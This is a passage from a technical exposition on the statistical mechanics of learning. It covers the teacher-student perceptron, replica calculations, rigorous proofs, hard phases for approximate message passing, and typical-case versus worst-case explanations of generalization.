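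ε = θ/π = arccos(R)/π.

An overlap R of 0 gives an error of ½, the same as tossing a coin. The error falls more steeply as R approaches 1, and is still 14 per cent at R = 0.9 and 4.5 per cent at R = 0.99. For R close to 1, arccos R is roughly √(2(1 − R)), so halving the error requires reducing 1 − R to a quarter of its value.

### Hebb's rule worked by hand

For one simple student, the whole learning curve follows from school geometry. Hebb's rule, which Hopfield used to store patterns, here tells the student to add up all the inputs, each multiplied by its label:

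w = Σ yₖ xₖ, with k running from 1 to n.

If the first coordinate axis points along w*, the label of an input is the sign of its first coordinate. The label times that coordinate is the coordinate's absolute value, so every example adds a positive amount to w in the teacher's direction. The average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable is √(2/π), about 0.80, so n examples add about n√(2/π) in total.

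In the other d − 1 directions the label has nothing to do with the coordinate, and multiplying by it only flips signs at random. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, compare this part of w to a random walk, in which each example is a step in a random direction. After n steps, each coordinate has a typical size of √n, and by Pythagoras's theorem the d − 1 coordinates together have a length of about √(nd). The cosine of the angle between w and the first axis is then

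R = n√(2/π) / √(2n²/π + nd).

Putting in n = αd makes d cancel:

R = √(2α/(2α + π)).

With one example per input dimension (α = 1), the overlap is 0.62 and the error is 0.286. With ten per dimension, the overlap is 0.93 and the error is 0.120. For large α the error approaches 1/√(2πα), so halving it takes four times as many examples. Horner and Kühn also point out that the Hebb student never classifies all its training examples correctly, although some choice of weights would. The Hebb rule gives every example the same importance, including those the student already classifies correctly.

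### Why one number is enough

This calculation replaced two random lengths by their typical values. With α = 1, each length usually deviates from its typical value by about 2 per cent when d = 1,000, and by less than 0.1 per cent when d = 1,000,000. In the high-dimensional limit, practically every data set gives the same R, a property physicists call self-averaging. Symmetry has already reduced the student's d weights to one angle, and the large dimension makes that angle independent of the particular examples, so one can predict the error without knowing any single weight.

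The limit is a good guide to networks of moderate size. In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) found that predictions for d → ∞ agreed with simulations of three standard training methods at d = 1,000, averaged over 20 runs, with error bars too small to see on the plots. The assumption that all input directions are equally important matters more than the assumption of infinite size, because without it a single angle no longer determines the error. The theory of structured data covers that case.

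Hebb's rule was easy to analyze because it gives an explicit formula for w. Most training methods define w only indirectly, as the minimum of some function or as one of many solutions, so finding the overlap requires a different calculation.

### The replica calculation

The Gibbs student picks its weights at random from all those that classify every training example correctly. The fraction of the sphere that these weights occupy, Z, is Gardner's volume with the teacher's labels in place of random ones. As in Gardner's problem, the quantity to average is log Z.

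The replica method begins with an exact identity. For small r, Zʳ = exp(r log Z) is close to 1 + r log Z, and therefore

E log Z = lim (E Zʳ − 1)/r as r → 0,

where E is the average over data sets and teachers. (Most papers write n for r, but n is the number of examples here.) The logarithm is hard to average and the power is not. When r is a whole number, Zʳ is the volume available to r students, w¹ to wʳ, that must all satisfy the same examples.

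The first step is the average over the data. Hold the teacher, now called w⁰, and the r students fixed, give them all the length √d, and consider one random input x. The r + 1 weighted sums wᵃ·x/√d are Gaussian numbers, and the covariance of any two of them is the overlap

Qₐᵦ = wᵃ·wᵇ/d (row a, column b of the matrix Q).

The probability P(Q) that all the students agree with the teacher on this input therefore depends only on the overlap matrix Q. The n inputs are independent, so the probability of agreement on all of them is P(Q)ⁿ. The data no longer appear in the problem, but the students now depend on each other, because students with large overlaps are more likely to agree.

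The second step sorts the weight vectors by their overlaps. Random vectors in high dimension are almost perpendicular, so large overlaps are rare. The share of all choices of r + 1 vectors that have a given matrix Q is, apart from factors that do not matter for large d, the determinant of Q to the power d/2. Hence

E Zʳ ≈ ∫ dQ exp{ d [½ log det Q + α log P(Q)] }.

The integral over (r + 1)d weights is now an integral over a small matrix. The exponent is proportional to d, so when d is large, the matrix that maximises the expression in square brackets dominates the integral. The saddle-point approximation therefore replaces the integral with a maximisation over this matrix.

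The third step is to guess the form of that matrix. Replica symmetry assumes that any two students have the same overlap q and that every student has the same overlap R with the teacher. For the Gibbs student, R also equals q, because the teacher and each student are random vectors that fit all the examples, and the data cannot distinguish one from the other. The matrix then has 1 on its diagonal and q everywhere else, and its determinant is (1 − q)ʳ(1 + rq).

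P(Q) also becomes simple. With equal overlaps, each weighted sum consists of a part √q ξ that all the copies share and an independent part with variance 1 − q. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t, let s = √(q/(1 − q)), and let ∫Dξ stand for the average over a standard Gaussian number ξ. Then

P(Q) = 2 ∫Dξ Φ(sξ)ʳ⁺¹.

Neither formula needs r to be a whole number any more. The last step lets r go to zero, which gives

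(1/d) E log Z → max over q of { ½[q + log(1 − q)] + 2α ∫Dξ Φ(sξ) log Φ(sξ) }.

At the maximum the derivative with respect to q is zero, and this condition is an equation for the overlap:

q = (α/π) ∫Dξ exp(−s²ξ²)/Φ(sξ).

Aubin and colleagues write the same condition as two equations with an auxiliary variable, a form that also covers other kinds of teacher. The condition reduces a learning problem with perhaps millions of weights to one equation for one number, q. This equation has no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it at once for any α.

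### The Hebb, Gibbs and Bayes-optimal students

The Gibbs student has an overlap of q with the teacher, so its error is arccos(q)/π. The Bayes-optimal student does better by taking a majority vote among all the weight vectors that fit the examples. No method can have a lower average error with the same data and the same knowledge of how they were generated. In the high-dimensional limit, a single perceptron with the average weight vector ŵ gives the same answers as the vote. This is because the weighted sums for a new input x scatter symmetrically around ŵ·x, so the majority has the same sign as ŵ·x. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) note in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* that this perceptron is optimal for sign labels. Horner and Kühn wrote that no single perceptron can reproduce the Bayes-optimal student's answers, which is true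 in general for finite d but not in the high-dimensional limit.

The vector ŵ is shorter than the vectors it averages, because their differences cancel. Its squared length divided by d equals q, the mean overlap of two independent voters, and its scalar product with the teacher divided by d is also q. The cosine of the angle between ŵ and the teacher is therefore q/√q = √q, and the Bayes-optimal error is arccos(√q)/π. Solving the equation for q numerically gives the values in the table.

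| Examples per dimension, α | Hebb | Gibbs | Bayes-optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.338 | 0.254 |
| 3 | 0.199 | 0.181 | 0.130 |
| 10 | 0.120 | 0.062 | 0.044 |
| Large α | 0.40/√α | 0.62/α | 0.44/α |

At α = 1 the Gibbs student does worse than the Hebb student, even though the Hebb student makes mistakes on its training examples and the Gibbs student makes none. So many rules still fit the data that a random choice among them is a poor one. Hebb's rule benefits from averaging, and for very small α it is nearly optimal. The equation gives q ≈ 2α/π, so the Bayes-optimal overlap √q is the same as Hebb's to a first approximation.

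The order changes with more data. Aubin and colleagues show that for large α the gap 1 − q shrinks as 1/(kα)², with k ≈ 0.72. The angle between the Bayes-optimal student and the teacher is then about √(1 − q), which gives an error of 0.44/α. For the Gibbs student the angle is √2 times as large, and the error is 0.62/α. To get the error below 1 per cent, the Bayes-optimal student needs about 44 examples per dimension, the Gibbs student 62 and the Hebb student almost 1,600.

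### Matched and mismatched students

The equality of q and R, on which the short derivation relied, holds only for a matched student. Such a student is not given the teacher's weights, but it uses the correct form of the rule, distribution of the weights and level of label noise. A wrong noise level alone breaks the equality. *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* gives the teacher and student separate noise levels, and the teacher has the properties of a typical Gibbs student only when the two levels are equal.

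People who train networks on real data do not know how the data arose, so their networks are mismatched students. They usually choose a loss, which is a penalty for wrong or uncertain answers, and minimise its sum over the training examples. They often add a second penalty, λ|w|²/2, to keep the weights small. The replica method also works for such students, but R, q and the length of w are then separate unknowns, each with its own equation.

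Mismatch can raise the error a great deal or hardly at all. Aubin and colleagues examined students with three common losses, all learning from the same perceptron teacher. The square loss treats the labels +1 and −1 as numbers to be approximated, and its error falls only as 0.24/√α, even with the best value of λ. (Hebb's rule is the limiting case of extremely large λ.) The logistic loss, a standard choice for classification, comes within about 0.00001 of the Bayes-optimal error when λ is well chosen. The third student places its dividing surface as far as possible from the nearest examples, as support vector machines do, and its error falls as 0.50/α. Horner and Kühn had quoted 0.57/α for this student, but the later value comes with a derivation and agrees with simulations.

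The ranking of training methods in a teacher-student model depends on the teacher, and the logistic loss is close to optimal only for some teachers. Aubin and colleagues also tried a teacher that answers +1 only when its weighted sum lies within a certain interval. No perceptron can represent this rule, and logistic regression performed very badly on it.

A mismatched student can also miss regularities that a matched one would use. If each of the teacher's weights is either +1 or −1, a student trained with the penalty λ|w|²/2 does exactly as well as it would if the teacher's weights were Gaussian. A matched student searches only vectors of +1s and −1s, and with enough examples it can recover the rule perfectly.

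### Which steps lacked proof, and what mathematicians and physicists proved later

The identity for E log Z and the average over Gaussian inputs are exact, and the saddle-point step is sound for any fixed whole number r. To take r to zero, however, one has to use a formula derived for r = 1, 2, 3 and so on at values between the whole numbers. Many functions agree at all whole numbers and differ elsewhere (adding a multiple of sin πr, for example, changes a function only between them), so one has to assume that the obvious formula is the right one. The calculation also lets d go to infinity before r goes to zero, although the quantity of interest requires the opposite order. Aubin and colleagues call these points crucial but do not justify them. Replica symmetry is a further assumption, and it was the one that failed for Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's magnet.

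Gabrié and colleagues trace its validity for a matched student to the Nishimori condition, named after the Japanese physicist Hidetoshi Nishimori. Under this condition, one can replace the teacher in any average over data sets with a student drawn at random from those compatible with the data. This interchangeability, which made R equal to q, can also be used to show that the overlap does not fluctuate in the limit. In Parisi's spin glass, by contrast, the overlap of two copies takes a range of values.

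Jean Barbier, Florent Krzakala, Nicolas Macris, Léo Miolane and Lenka Zdeborová turned this into a proof in 2017. Their theorem covers matched students for generalized linear models, such as the perceptron, in which the output is any function of one weighted sum, with or without noise. The teacher's weights can come from almost any distribution if they are independent, and the inputs need not be Gaussian if their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

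Barbier and colleagues did not try to justify the limit r → 0. They avoided replicas altogether, with a method called adaptive interpolation:

1. They define a family of problems with a dial t that runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the problem is the original one. At t = 1 it has come apart into simple problems with one unknown each, such as estimating a single weight from a noisy measurement of it.
2. They calculate how the average of log Z changes as the dial turns. The result is the replica formula plus a remainder that depends on the fluctuations of the overlap.
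3. They use the Nishimori condition to show that the remainder vanishes for large systems. By choosing the path between the two ends suitably, they obtain an upper and a lower bound that coincide.

The theorem gives the limit of log Z, the overlap and the lowest possible generalization error. It confirmed calculations that physicists had made for the perceptron around 1990, including the Bayes-optimal learning curve of Opper and Haussler. Until then, rigorous results of this kind existed only for the linear case with Gaussian noise. Reeves and Pfister (2019) outline their proof for that case in *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE*. The result for the overlap holds at almost every sample ratio. The exceptions are ratios at which two values of q both attain the maximum, where the optimal student can improve suddenly.

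A student that minimises a loss is usually mismatched, and the Nishimori condition does not apply to it, but convexity can take the condition's place. A convex function has a single valley, so the solutions cannot split into separate groups as the states of a spin glass do. Krzakala co-wrote two proofs for convex training in 2020. The one with Aubin, Zdeborová and Yue Lu of Harvard uses an inequality that the mathematician Yehoram Gordon published in 1985. The inequality lets them replace the table of n × d random inputs with two random lists, of n and about d numbers, without changing the limit of the minimum. This leaves an optimisation over three numbers, and they show that its solution satisfies the replica equations. They carried this out in full for Gaussian inputs and the penalty λ|w|²/2.

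Gerbelot, Abbara and Krzakala (2020), in *Asymptotic Errors for Teacher-Student Convex Generalized Linear Models*, proved a more general formula that the Japanese physicist Yoshiyuki Kabashima had derived with replicas in 2008. The formula holds even when some combinations of inputs vary much more than others, as long as the directions in which they do so are random. The proof uses a relative of approximate message passing, an algorithm whose estimates have known statistics at every step. It shows that the algorithm converges to the minimum of the loss, so the minimum has the statistics that the algorithm's equations predict. Among other conditions, the theorem assumes without proof that the replica equations have exactly one solution.

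*Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025) extends the rigorous results to non-convex losses, within the range where replica symmetry holds. Networks with a hidden layer are harder because each of the student's K hidden units can overlap with each of the teacher's, so a K × K matrix replaces the single number R. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) reduce this matrix to two numbers by assuming that all hidden units behave alike. They also give the student the correct output weights from the start. Earlier theorems support some replica predictions for such networks when the student is matched. For students that minimise a general loss, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues rely on the replica method and check its predictions by training networks.

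## Phase transitions in learning, and rules that are learnable but hard to learn

When a perceptron teacher has Gaussian weights, the student's error falls smoothly as the number of examples grows. Other teachers can produce a phase transition, which is a sample ratio α at which the error, in the high-dimensional limit, stops being a smooth function of α. In a first-order transition the error jumps, as the density of water does when it freezes. In a continuous transition an order parameter starts to grow continuously from zero at a definite α, as the magnetisation of iron does on cooling. Both kinds of transition are more gradual in finite networks and sharpen as d increases.

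### A teacher with binary weights

The abrupt jump that Györgyi found occurs when each of the teacher's d weights is either +1 or −1 and the student knows this. Barbier and colleagues place it at a ratio of α ≈ 1.249. (Zdeborová's slides, *Understanding Machine Learning via Exactly Solvable Statistical Physics Models* (2021), give 1.245.) The Bayes-optimal student mislabels about 19 per cent of new inputs just below this ratio and none just above it.

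The error jumps because the data rule out the candidates closest to the teacher first. With d = 10,000 weights and n = 12,500 training examples, a candidate that differs from the teacher in a single weight makes an angle of 2/√d = 0.02 with it, and so disagrees with it on 0.64 per cent of inputs. That is about 80 of the training examples, so the candidate has practically no chance of fitting them all. Each candidate further away is even less likely to fit them all, but there are vastly more of these candidates, so some do by luck.

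The number of binary vectors with overlap R is about exp(dH), where H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) and p = (1 + R)/2 is the share of weights that agree with the teacher's. Each vector fits all n examples, and so survives, with probability (1 − arccos(R)/π)ⁿ. Multiplying the two gives a rough count of the expected survivors, which is below one at every R < 1 once α exceeds 1.448. The last survivors have an overlap of about 0.7, so about 15 per cent of their weights are wrong. The true threshold is lower because a few unusual data sets with many survivors inflate the average.

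A student could find the teacher above 1.249 by testing all 2ᵈ candidates, but for d = 100 there are already about 10³⁰.

### Approximate message passing and state evolution

The best known fast method for this problem is approximate message passing (AMP). It keeps an estimate ŵᵢ of each weight, together with a measure of its uncertainty, and revises both in rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. For every training example, AMP computes the weighted sum that the current estimates imply. It subtracts a correction for the influence that this same example had on the estimates in the previous round.
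2. It compares the sum with the label and works out how far the sum should move. A confident, correct prediction hardly moves, while a confident wrong one moves a long way.
3. For every weight, it adds up these moves over all examples, each multiplied by the input that belongs to the weight. It rescales the total and adds it to the old estimate. The result, Rᵢ, behaves like the teacher's weight plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/r.
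4. It combines Rᵢ with the knowledge that the weight is +1 or −1. The new estimate is ŵᵢ = tanh(rRᵢ), which is close to ±1 if the evidence is strong and close to 0 if it is weak.

The correction in step 1 plays the same role as leaving out one spin in the cavity method. Without it, AMP would count an example's own earlier influence as new evidence, and the noise in step 3 would no longer be Gaussian.

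Because the noise is Gaussian, two numbers describe a whole round: the precision r and the scalar product of estimate and teacher, q = ŵ·w*/d. With s = √(q/(1 − q)) and the notation of the replica calculation, they obey

r = α/(π(1 − q)) ∫Dξ exp(−s²ξ²)/Φ(sξ),

new q = ∫Dξ tanh(r + √r ξ).

The first equation summarises steps 1 to 3, and the second summarises step 4. Together they are called state evolution. One starts from q = 0, where AMP's estimate contains no information about the teacher, and applies the equations in turn until q stops changing. The error is then arccos(√q)/π. Mathematicians have proved that, as d goes to infinity, state evolution correctly gives AMP's error after any fixed number of rounds.

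For α below 1.249, the final q is the Bayes-optimal value, so AMP does as well as any method could. Above 1.249, the optimal student recovers the teacher exactly, but AMP still stops at a partial overlap. Its error declines gradually from 19 to about 11 per cent as α increases, and falls to zero only at α ≈ 1.493. The sample ratios between the two thresholds form the hard phase, in which the data suffice to learn the rule but no known efficient algorithm learns it.

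### Two maxima

The free entropy, which is the free energy with its sign reversed, explains both thresholds. The replica calculation maximises this function over q to find the overlap. Barbier and colleagues point out that state evolution has its fixed points exactly where the function is flat. The highest maximum gives the optimal error, but AMP starts from a small q and stops at the first maximum it reaches.

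For the binary perceptron, one maximum is at q = 1, the teacher itself. At moderate α there is a second maximum at a lower overlap. If it is higher than the one at q = 1 by h, about exp(hd) wrong candidates still fit all the data. More examples lower this second maximum. At α = 1.249 the two maxima are equally high and the wrong candidates run out, so the optimal overlap jumps to 1. The second maximum is still there, with a dip between it and the teacher. It flattens out and disappears only at α = 1.493, and from then on AMP can reach the teacher.

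Zdeborová compares the hard phase to supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point although ice is more stable. Dropping a grain of ice into the water makes the rest freeze. Similarly, AMP would recover the teacher's weights if it were given enough of them to start beyond the dip.

Some perceptrons have no hard phase. If some of the teacher's weights are zero and the others Gaussian, Barbier and colleagues find a smooth curve that AMP attains at every α. Hard phases can also occur when the rule is not a simple threshold. Barbier and colleagues also studied a teacher with binary weights whose label depends only on whether the size of the weighted sum exceeds a fixed value, chosen so that both labels are equally common. Each label then carries one bit, so d labels suffice in principle to determine d binary weights. AMP needs 1.566 labels per weight. Below 1.36 labels per weight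 it does no better than guessing, because reversing the sign of every weight leaves all the labels unchanged, so AMP has no direction to follow when it starts from q = 0.

### Hidden units that specialise

A network with a hidden layer can have another kind of transition. In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) studied a teacher made of K perceptrons that vote on the label with equal weight. The student has the same structure and must find the teacher's K weight vectors. With few examples, the optimal student's estimates are the same for every hidden unit. Above a certain α, the units specialise, each aligning with a different unit of the teacher.

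For two hidden units with Gaussian weights, specialisation sets in continuously at α ≈ 2.04. Below this value, the student's estimate does not distinguish the two vectors that produced the labels; above it, the error drops quickly. AMP reaches the optimal error throughout, and runs with d = 10,000 agreed closely with state evolution. A network of purely linear units never specialises.

With two hidden units and binary weights, perfect learning becomes possible at α ≈ 1.54. AMP's units begin to specialise at 1.58, but AMP does not fully recover the teacher until 1.99.

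The gap becomes much larger with many hidden units, even with Gaussian weights. Specialisation is then a first-order transition at α ≈ 7.65K. Below this threshold, the error levels off at about 0.28 (guessing gives 0.5) because the student has learned only the average of the teacher's units. Above the threshold, the optimal error drops abruptly, then decreases as 1.25K/α. AMP's error stays at about 0.28 until α is of the order of K². With 100 hidden units, about 765 examples per input dimension are enough in principle, but AMP needs on the order of 10,000.

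| Teacher | Low or zero error possible above α ≈ | AMP achieves it above α ≈ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptron, binary weights | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| Perceptron that answers by the size of the sum, binary weights | 1 | 1.566 |
| Perceptron that outputs the sum without its sign, Gaussian weights | 1 | 1.128 |
| Committee of 2, binary weights | 1.54 | 1.99 |
| Committee of many (K), Gaussian weights | 7.65K | order of K² |

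These figures for committees are slightly less rigorously established than those for perceptrons, because Aubin and colleagues proved the replica formula for a fixed number K of hidden units only under a technical assumption, and then took K to infinity.

### Whether a better algorithm could exist

State evolution proves that AMP fails in the hard phase, but not that every polynomial-time algorithm fails there. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Barbier and colleagues say it is an open question whether a better polynomial-time algorithm exists, and tend to think that none does. Aubin and colleagues say that AMP's failure strongly suggests there is none. The final report on Zdeborová's first ERC grant, CORDIS's *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, describes algorithms like AMP as "conjectured optimal among all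 polynomial ones".

Some of the best evidence comes from low-degree polynomials. Researchers treat an algorithm as a polynomial in the data and use its degree to measure its complexity. In a network of acquaintances, for instance, the number of links is a polynomial of degree 1 and the number of triangles is a polynomial of degree 3. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, explains that the critical degree is about the logarithm of the problem's size because many of the best methods look for the leading eigenvector of a matrix, which repeated multiplication finds in roughly that many steps. A proof that every polynomial of slightly higher degree fails therefore rules out most of the known techniques. Wein lists dozens of problems in which such polynomials fail at the same point as the best known algorithms.

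Statistical-query bounds rule out a different class of algorithms, which cannot look at single examples and can only ask for the average of some function over the data. Each answer has a small error chosen by an adversary. Many common methods can work under this restriction, and for many problems researchers have proved that any such algorithm would need an enormous number of queries in the hard phase. But Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that the bounds can be too pessimistic. To find a hidden pattern in a four-dimensional table of noisy numbers with p entries along each side, query algorithms need at least about p³ samples, whereas a fast eigenvector method needs about p². Wein adds that for detection problems, the standard ways of proving the two kinds of bound are often equivalent, so agreement between the bounds there is not independent confirmation.

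The evidence is also less direct for AMP than for fast algorithms in general. Most low-degree results concern powers of the problem's size, whereas the binary perceptron's hard phase, from 1.249 to 1.493, depends on constants. For the related problem of recovering a hidden vector from a noisy matrix, researchers have proved AMP optimal only among polynomials of constant degree. Maleki and colleagues therefore call the rigorous evidence limited.

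Other polynomial-time algorithms have outperformed AMP on some problems. In planted clique, for example, the task is to find a group of k mutual acquaintances hidden in a random network of N people. AMP finds the group down to k = √(N/e), about 0.61√N, while slower polynomial-time algorithms succeed at any fixed fraction of √N. Wein points out that AMP has no setting that uses extra time to improve accuracy. So a failure of AMP alone is weaker evidence of hardness than a failure of all low-degree polynomials.

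### Lattice methods and the reply from noise

That stronger evidence also has exceptions. In one problem, the learner receives a random d-dimensional subspace of an N-dimensional space and has to find a vector of +1s and −1s hidden in it. Low-degree polynomials work only if d is much smaller than √N. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which searches for unusually short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), works for every d up to N − 1. An older example is a system of equations that each fix whether the sum of three unknown bits is odd or even. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, solves the system easily in a range where low-degree polynomials, statistical queries and the physicists' methods all predict that the problem is hard.

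Defenders of the predictions reply that these algorithms depend on perfect data. If a small fraction of the parity equations is wrong, elimination fails and the problem appears to be hard exactly where predicted. LLL also tolerates almost no noise. On this view, the predicted threshold is the one that matters in practice, because real data are never exact.

The reply is a stronger defence of the general theory than of the binary perceptron, whose labels are free of noise, so an attack that needs perfect data would be fair there. However, the known attacks do not apply directly to the perceptron, because they use the exact equations that the subspace and parity problems provide, while a label of +1 or −1 gives only an inequality for the weights.

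At least one version of the claim is false even for problems that withstand noise. In 2018 the computer scientist Samuel Hopkins conjectured that, for a precisely defined class of such problems, low-degree failure implies that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. About seven years later, a counterexample built on an error-correcting code refuted the conjecture. Wein still considers the method's record a resounding success, but admits that nobody has defined the class of problems to which it applies.

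### The conjectures behind the gaps, and the end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A proof that no fast algorithm works in the hard phase would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no polynomial-time algorithm. Present methods cannot derive the hardness of a hard phase from P ≠ NP, because P ≠ NP concerns the worst instances of a problem and a hard phase concerns typical ones. The gaps therefore rest on separate conjectures, either that AMP is optimal for these models or that low-degree polynomials are as strong as any fast algorithm for problems of this type. For some statistical problems, though not the teacher-student models above, researchers have proved that a fast algorithm would also give one for planted clique, random k-SAT or certain lattice problems used in cryptography. The gaps in those statistical problems therefore exist if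 the corresponding older problems are hard, as is widely believed.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted another long-standing belief of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that, in the worst case, 3-SAT with N variables takes at least 2ᶜᴺ steps for some c > 0 (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). According to the theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new algorithm takes about 2 to the power N log log N/√log N steps, which for large N is less than any 2ᶜᴺ but still far more than polynomial. Fortnow adds that the consequences people had drawn from the hypothesis could still be true.

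Fortnow does not discuss typical instances or learning, but comparing the statements suggests that the hard phases survive. The conjectures behind them rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, and none of them is the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Random k-SAT comes closest to the new result, but the new algorithm is too slow to refute its hardness in that sense. The result may still weaken the case for the hard phase indirectly, because part of that case is that able people have looked for a better algorithm and not found one, and the same was true of 3-SAT.

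The new algorithm does not speed up the search for a binary teacher either. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The same is true of the perceptron, where a standard translation needs at least about nd extra variables to add up d terms for each of n examples. The algorithm would then be slower than trying all 2ᵈ weight vectors.

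## Typical-case and worst-case explanations of generalization

The physicists' learning curves described so far are typical-case results, each for one kind of teacher and one distribution of inputs. Statistical learning theory, which mathematicians and computer scientists have developed since about 1970, uses worst-case analysis to look for guarantees that hold for any distribution. Researchers have used both approaches to explain why a network that fits its training data is also right about new data.

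### Guarantees for a whole class of functions

A guarantee of this kind covers a class of functions, such as all the functions a given network can compute with some choice of weights. The student picks its function after seeing the data, so the guarantee must hold for every function it might pick. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls this property uniform convergence, meaning that with enough examples, the training error and the generalization error are probably close for all functions in the class at once.

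In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved that a class has this property exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A perceptron with d weights has VC dimension d, because Cover's formula gives all 2ᵈ labellings for d points in general position but only 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 2 of the 2ᵈ⁺¹ labellings for d + 1 points. The gap between the two errors is at most a constant times √(VC dimension/n), which for the perceptron is a constant divided by √α.

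The Rademacher complexity gives a tighter bound because it takes the inputs into account. One gives the n inputs random labels σₖ = ±1 and looks for the function f in the class that agrees with them best:

Rad = E max over f of (1/n) Σ σₖ f(xₖ).

Rad is 1 if the class can fit any labels and close to 0 if it can hardly do better than chance. According to a theorem quoted by Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, every function in the class satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

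generalization error ≤ training error + Rad + √(log(1/δ)/n).

The bound holds for any rule that might have produced the labels. If Rad = 1, however, it is uninformative, because no error rate exceeds 1.

A typical-case result is an equation for the error rather than an upper bound on it. The formula for the Hebb student's error, for example, is exact in the high-dimensional limit, but a different teacher, student or input distribution requires a new calculation.

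### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image-recognition networks on photographs with random labels. One network had 1.6 million weights and 50,000 training images in ten categories. With the true labels, it classified all the training images and 86 per cent of new ones correctly. With random labels, it again matched every training label but did no better than chance on new images. A larger network learned 95 per cent of the random labels on about a million images in 1,000 categories. Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on true ones.

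Krzakala and Zdeborová, who co-wrote the Abbara paper, use this experiment to argue for typical-case theory. If a network can fit random labels, its Rademacher complexity is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous. The bound is so weak because it allows for data without any rule, whereas real data have one. They conclude that theorists should choose a model of the data and calculate the error. Krzakala wrote "Physicists do not like worst case analysis" on a 2019 slide in *Statistical Physics of Neural Nets*.

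The first step is correct for bounds that depend only on the network's architecture. Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary training can find weights that memorise random labels, even with standard penalties and other restraints on the network, so training is not confined to a small, harmless part of the class. Still, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more narrowly from the experiment that a useful bound must take account of something besides the architecture, such as the size of the weights, the structure of the data or the training algorithm.

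Few people dispute that real data are easier to learn from than the worst case. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Who Builds Big Pictures From Small Details*, Zdeborová gives the example of medical images with millions of pixels. Computer scientists also criticize their own theory for this gap. An ERC project described in CORDIS's *Modern Challenges in Learning Theory* starts from the observation that learning often needs much less data than worst-case theory predicts. It addresses this with learning curves that depend on the data distribution, without assuming a teacher network. The weakness of worst-case bounds is therefore a reason to use more information about the data, and a solvable model is only one way to do so.

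### One example per weight

A perceptron can fit almost any random labels when α, the number of training examples per weight, is below 2. At α = 1, its Rademacher bound therefore allows a gap of 1 between training and generalization error, the largest possible. The Hebb student's gap at that α is only about 0.22, since it mislabels about 7 per cent of its training examples and 29 per cent of new inputs.

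This difference would remain even with a better proof. As in the calculation for Hebb's rule, let the first coordinate axis point along the teacher's weights. A student that uses only the other d − 1 coordinates faces random labels, and below α = 2 it can fit them all. But its weights are at right angles to the teacher's, so it is wrong on half of all new inputs. An error bound that holds for every perceptron must hold for this one, so at α = 1 it cannot be below ½. *Systems that can learn from examples* (Engel and Van den Broeck, 1993) uses replicas to calculate the largest gap that any perceptron has in the teacher-student model.

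The data here are typical, and only the student is worst-case. At α = 1, nearly all perceptrons that fit the examples have an error close to the Gibbs student's 0.338.

### Rademacher complexity as a ground-state energy

Gardner and Derrida had also studied random labels, and Abbara and colleagues found an exact relation between the two theories. They take the number of misclassified training examples as the energy of a weight vector. If a function gets a share e of random labels wrong, its average agreement with them, (1/n) Σ σₖ f(xₖ), is 1 − 2e. The best agreement therefore belongs to the weights with the lowest energy, which physicists call the ground state. If E₀ is the ground-state energy divided by d, then

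E₀ = (α/2)(1 − Rad).

Physicists who calculated the smallest possible number of errors beyond the storage capacity had thus been calculating Rademacher complexities without knowing it. The relation also lets physicists check their calculations against learning theory, which proves that the perceptron's Rademacher complexity falls as 1/√α for large α. The replica-symmetric calculation gives a slower decline, as 1/α^(1/3), so replica symmetry must fail here. Breaking the symmetry with one step of Parisi's scheme gives the correct exponent.

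Abbara and colleagues also looked for a network that generalizes well where the bound guarantees nothing. For a committee of K hidden units, Rad stays at 1 until α is of order K√(log K), while the Gibbs student's error falls as K/α once α is well above K. The example is limited because it lies in the committee's hard phase, where no known efficient algorithm finds such a student.

### Double descent

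Statisticians traditionally advised against models large enough to fit the training data perfectly, because they expected test error to fall at first as a model grows and then rise as it begins to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a different curve, which they called double descent. The test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit all the training data, and then falls again as the model grows.

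Physicists already knew a version of this. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) points out that F. Vallet and colleagues saw such a peak in simulations in 1989, and that Opper, Kinzel and two colleagues derived it in the high-dimensional limit in 1990. They kept the network fixed, varied the number of examples, and found the peak at α = 1.

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. The teacher outputs w*·x, with |w*| = 1, plus noise of variance σ². The student minimises the squared error on the training examples, and if several weight vectors fit perfectly, it takes the shortest. In the high-dimensional limit its mean squared error on new inputs, not counting their noise, is

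(1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α) for α < 1, and σ²/(α − 1) for α > 1.

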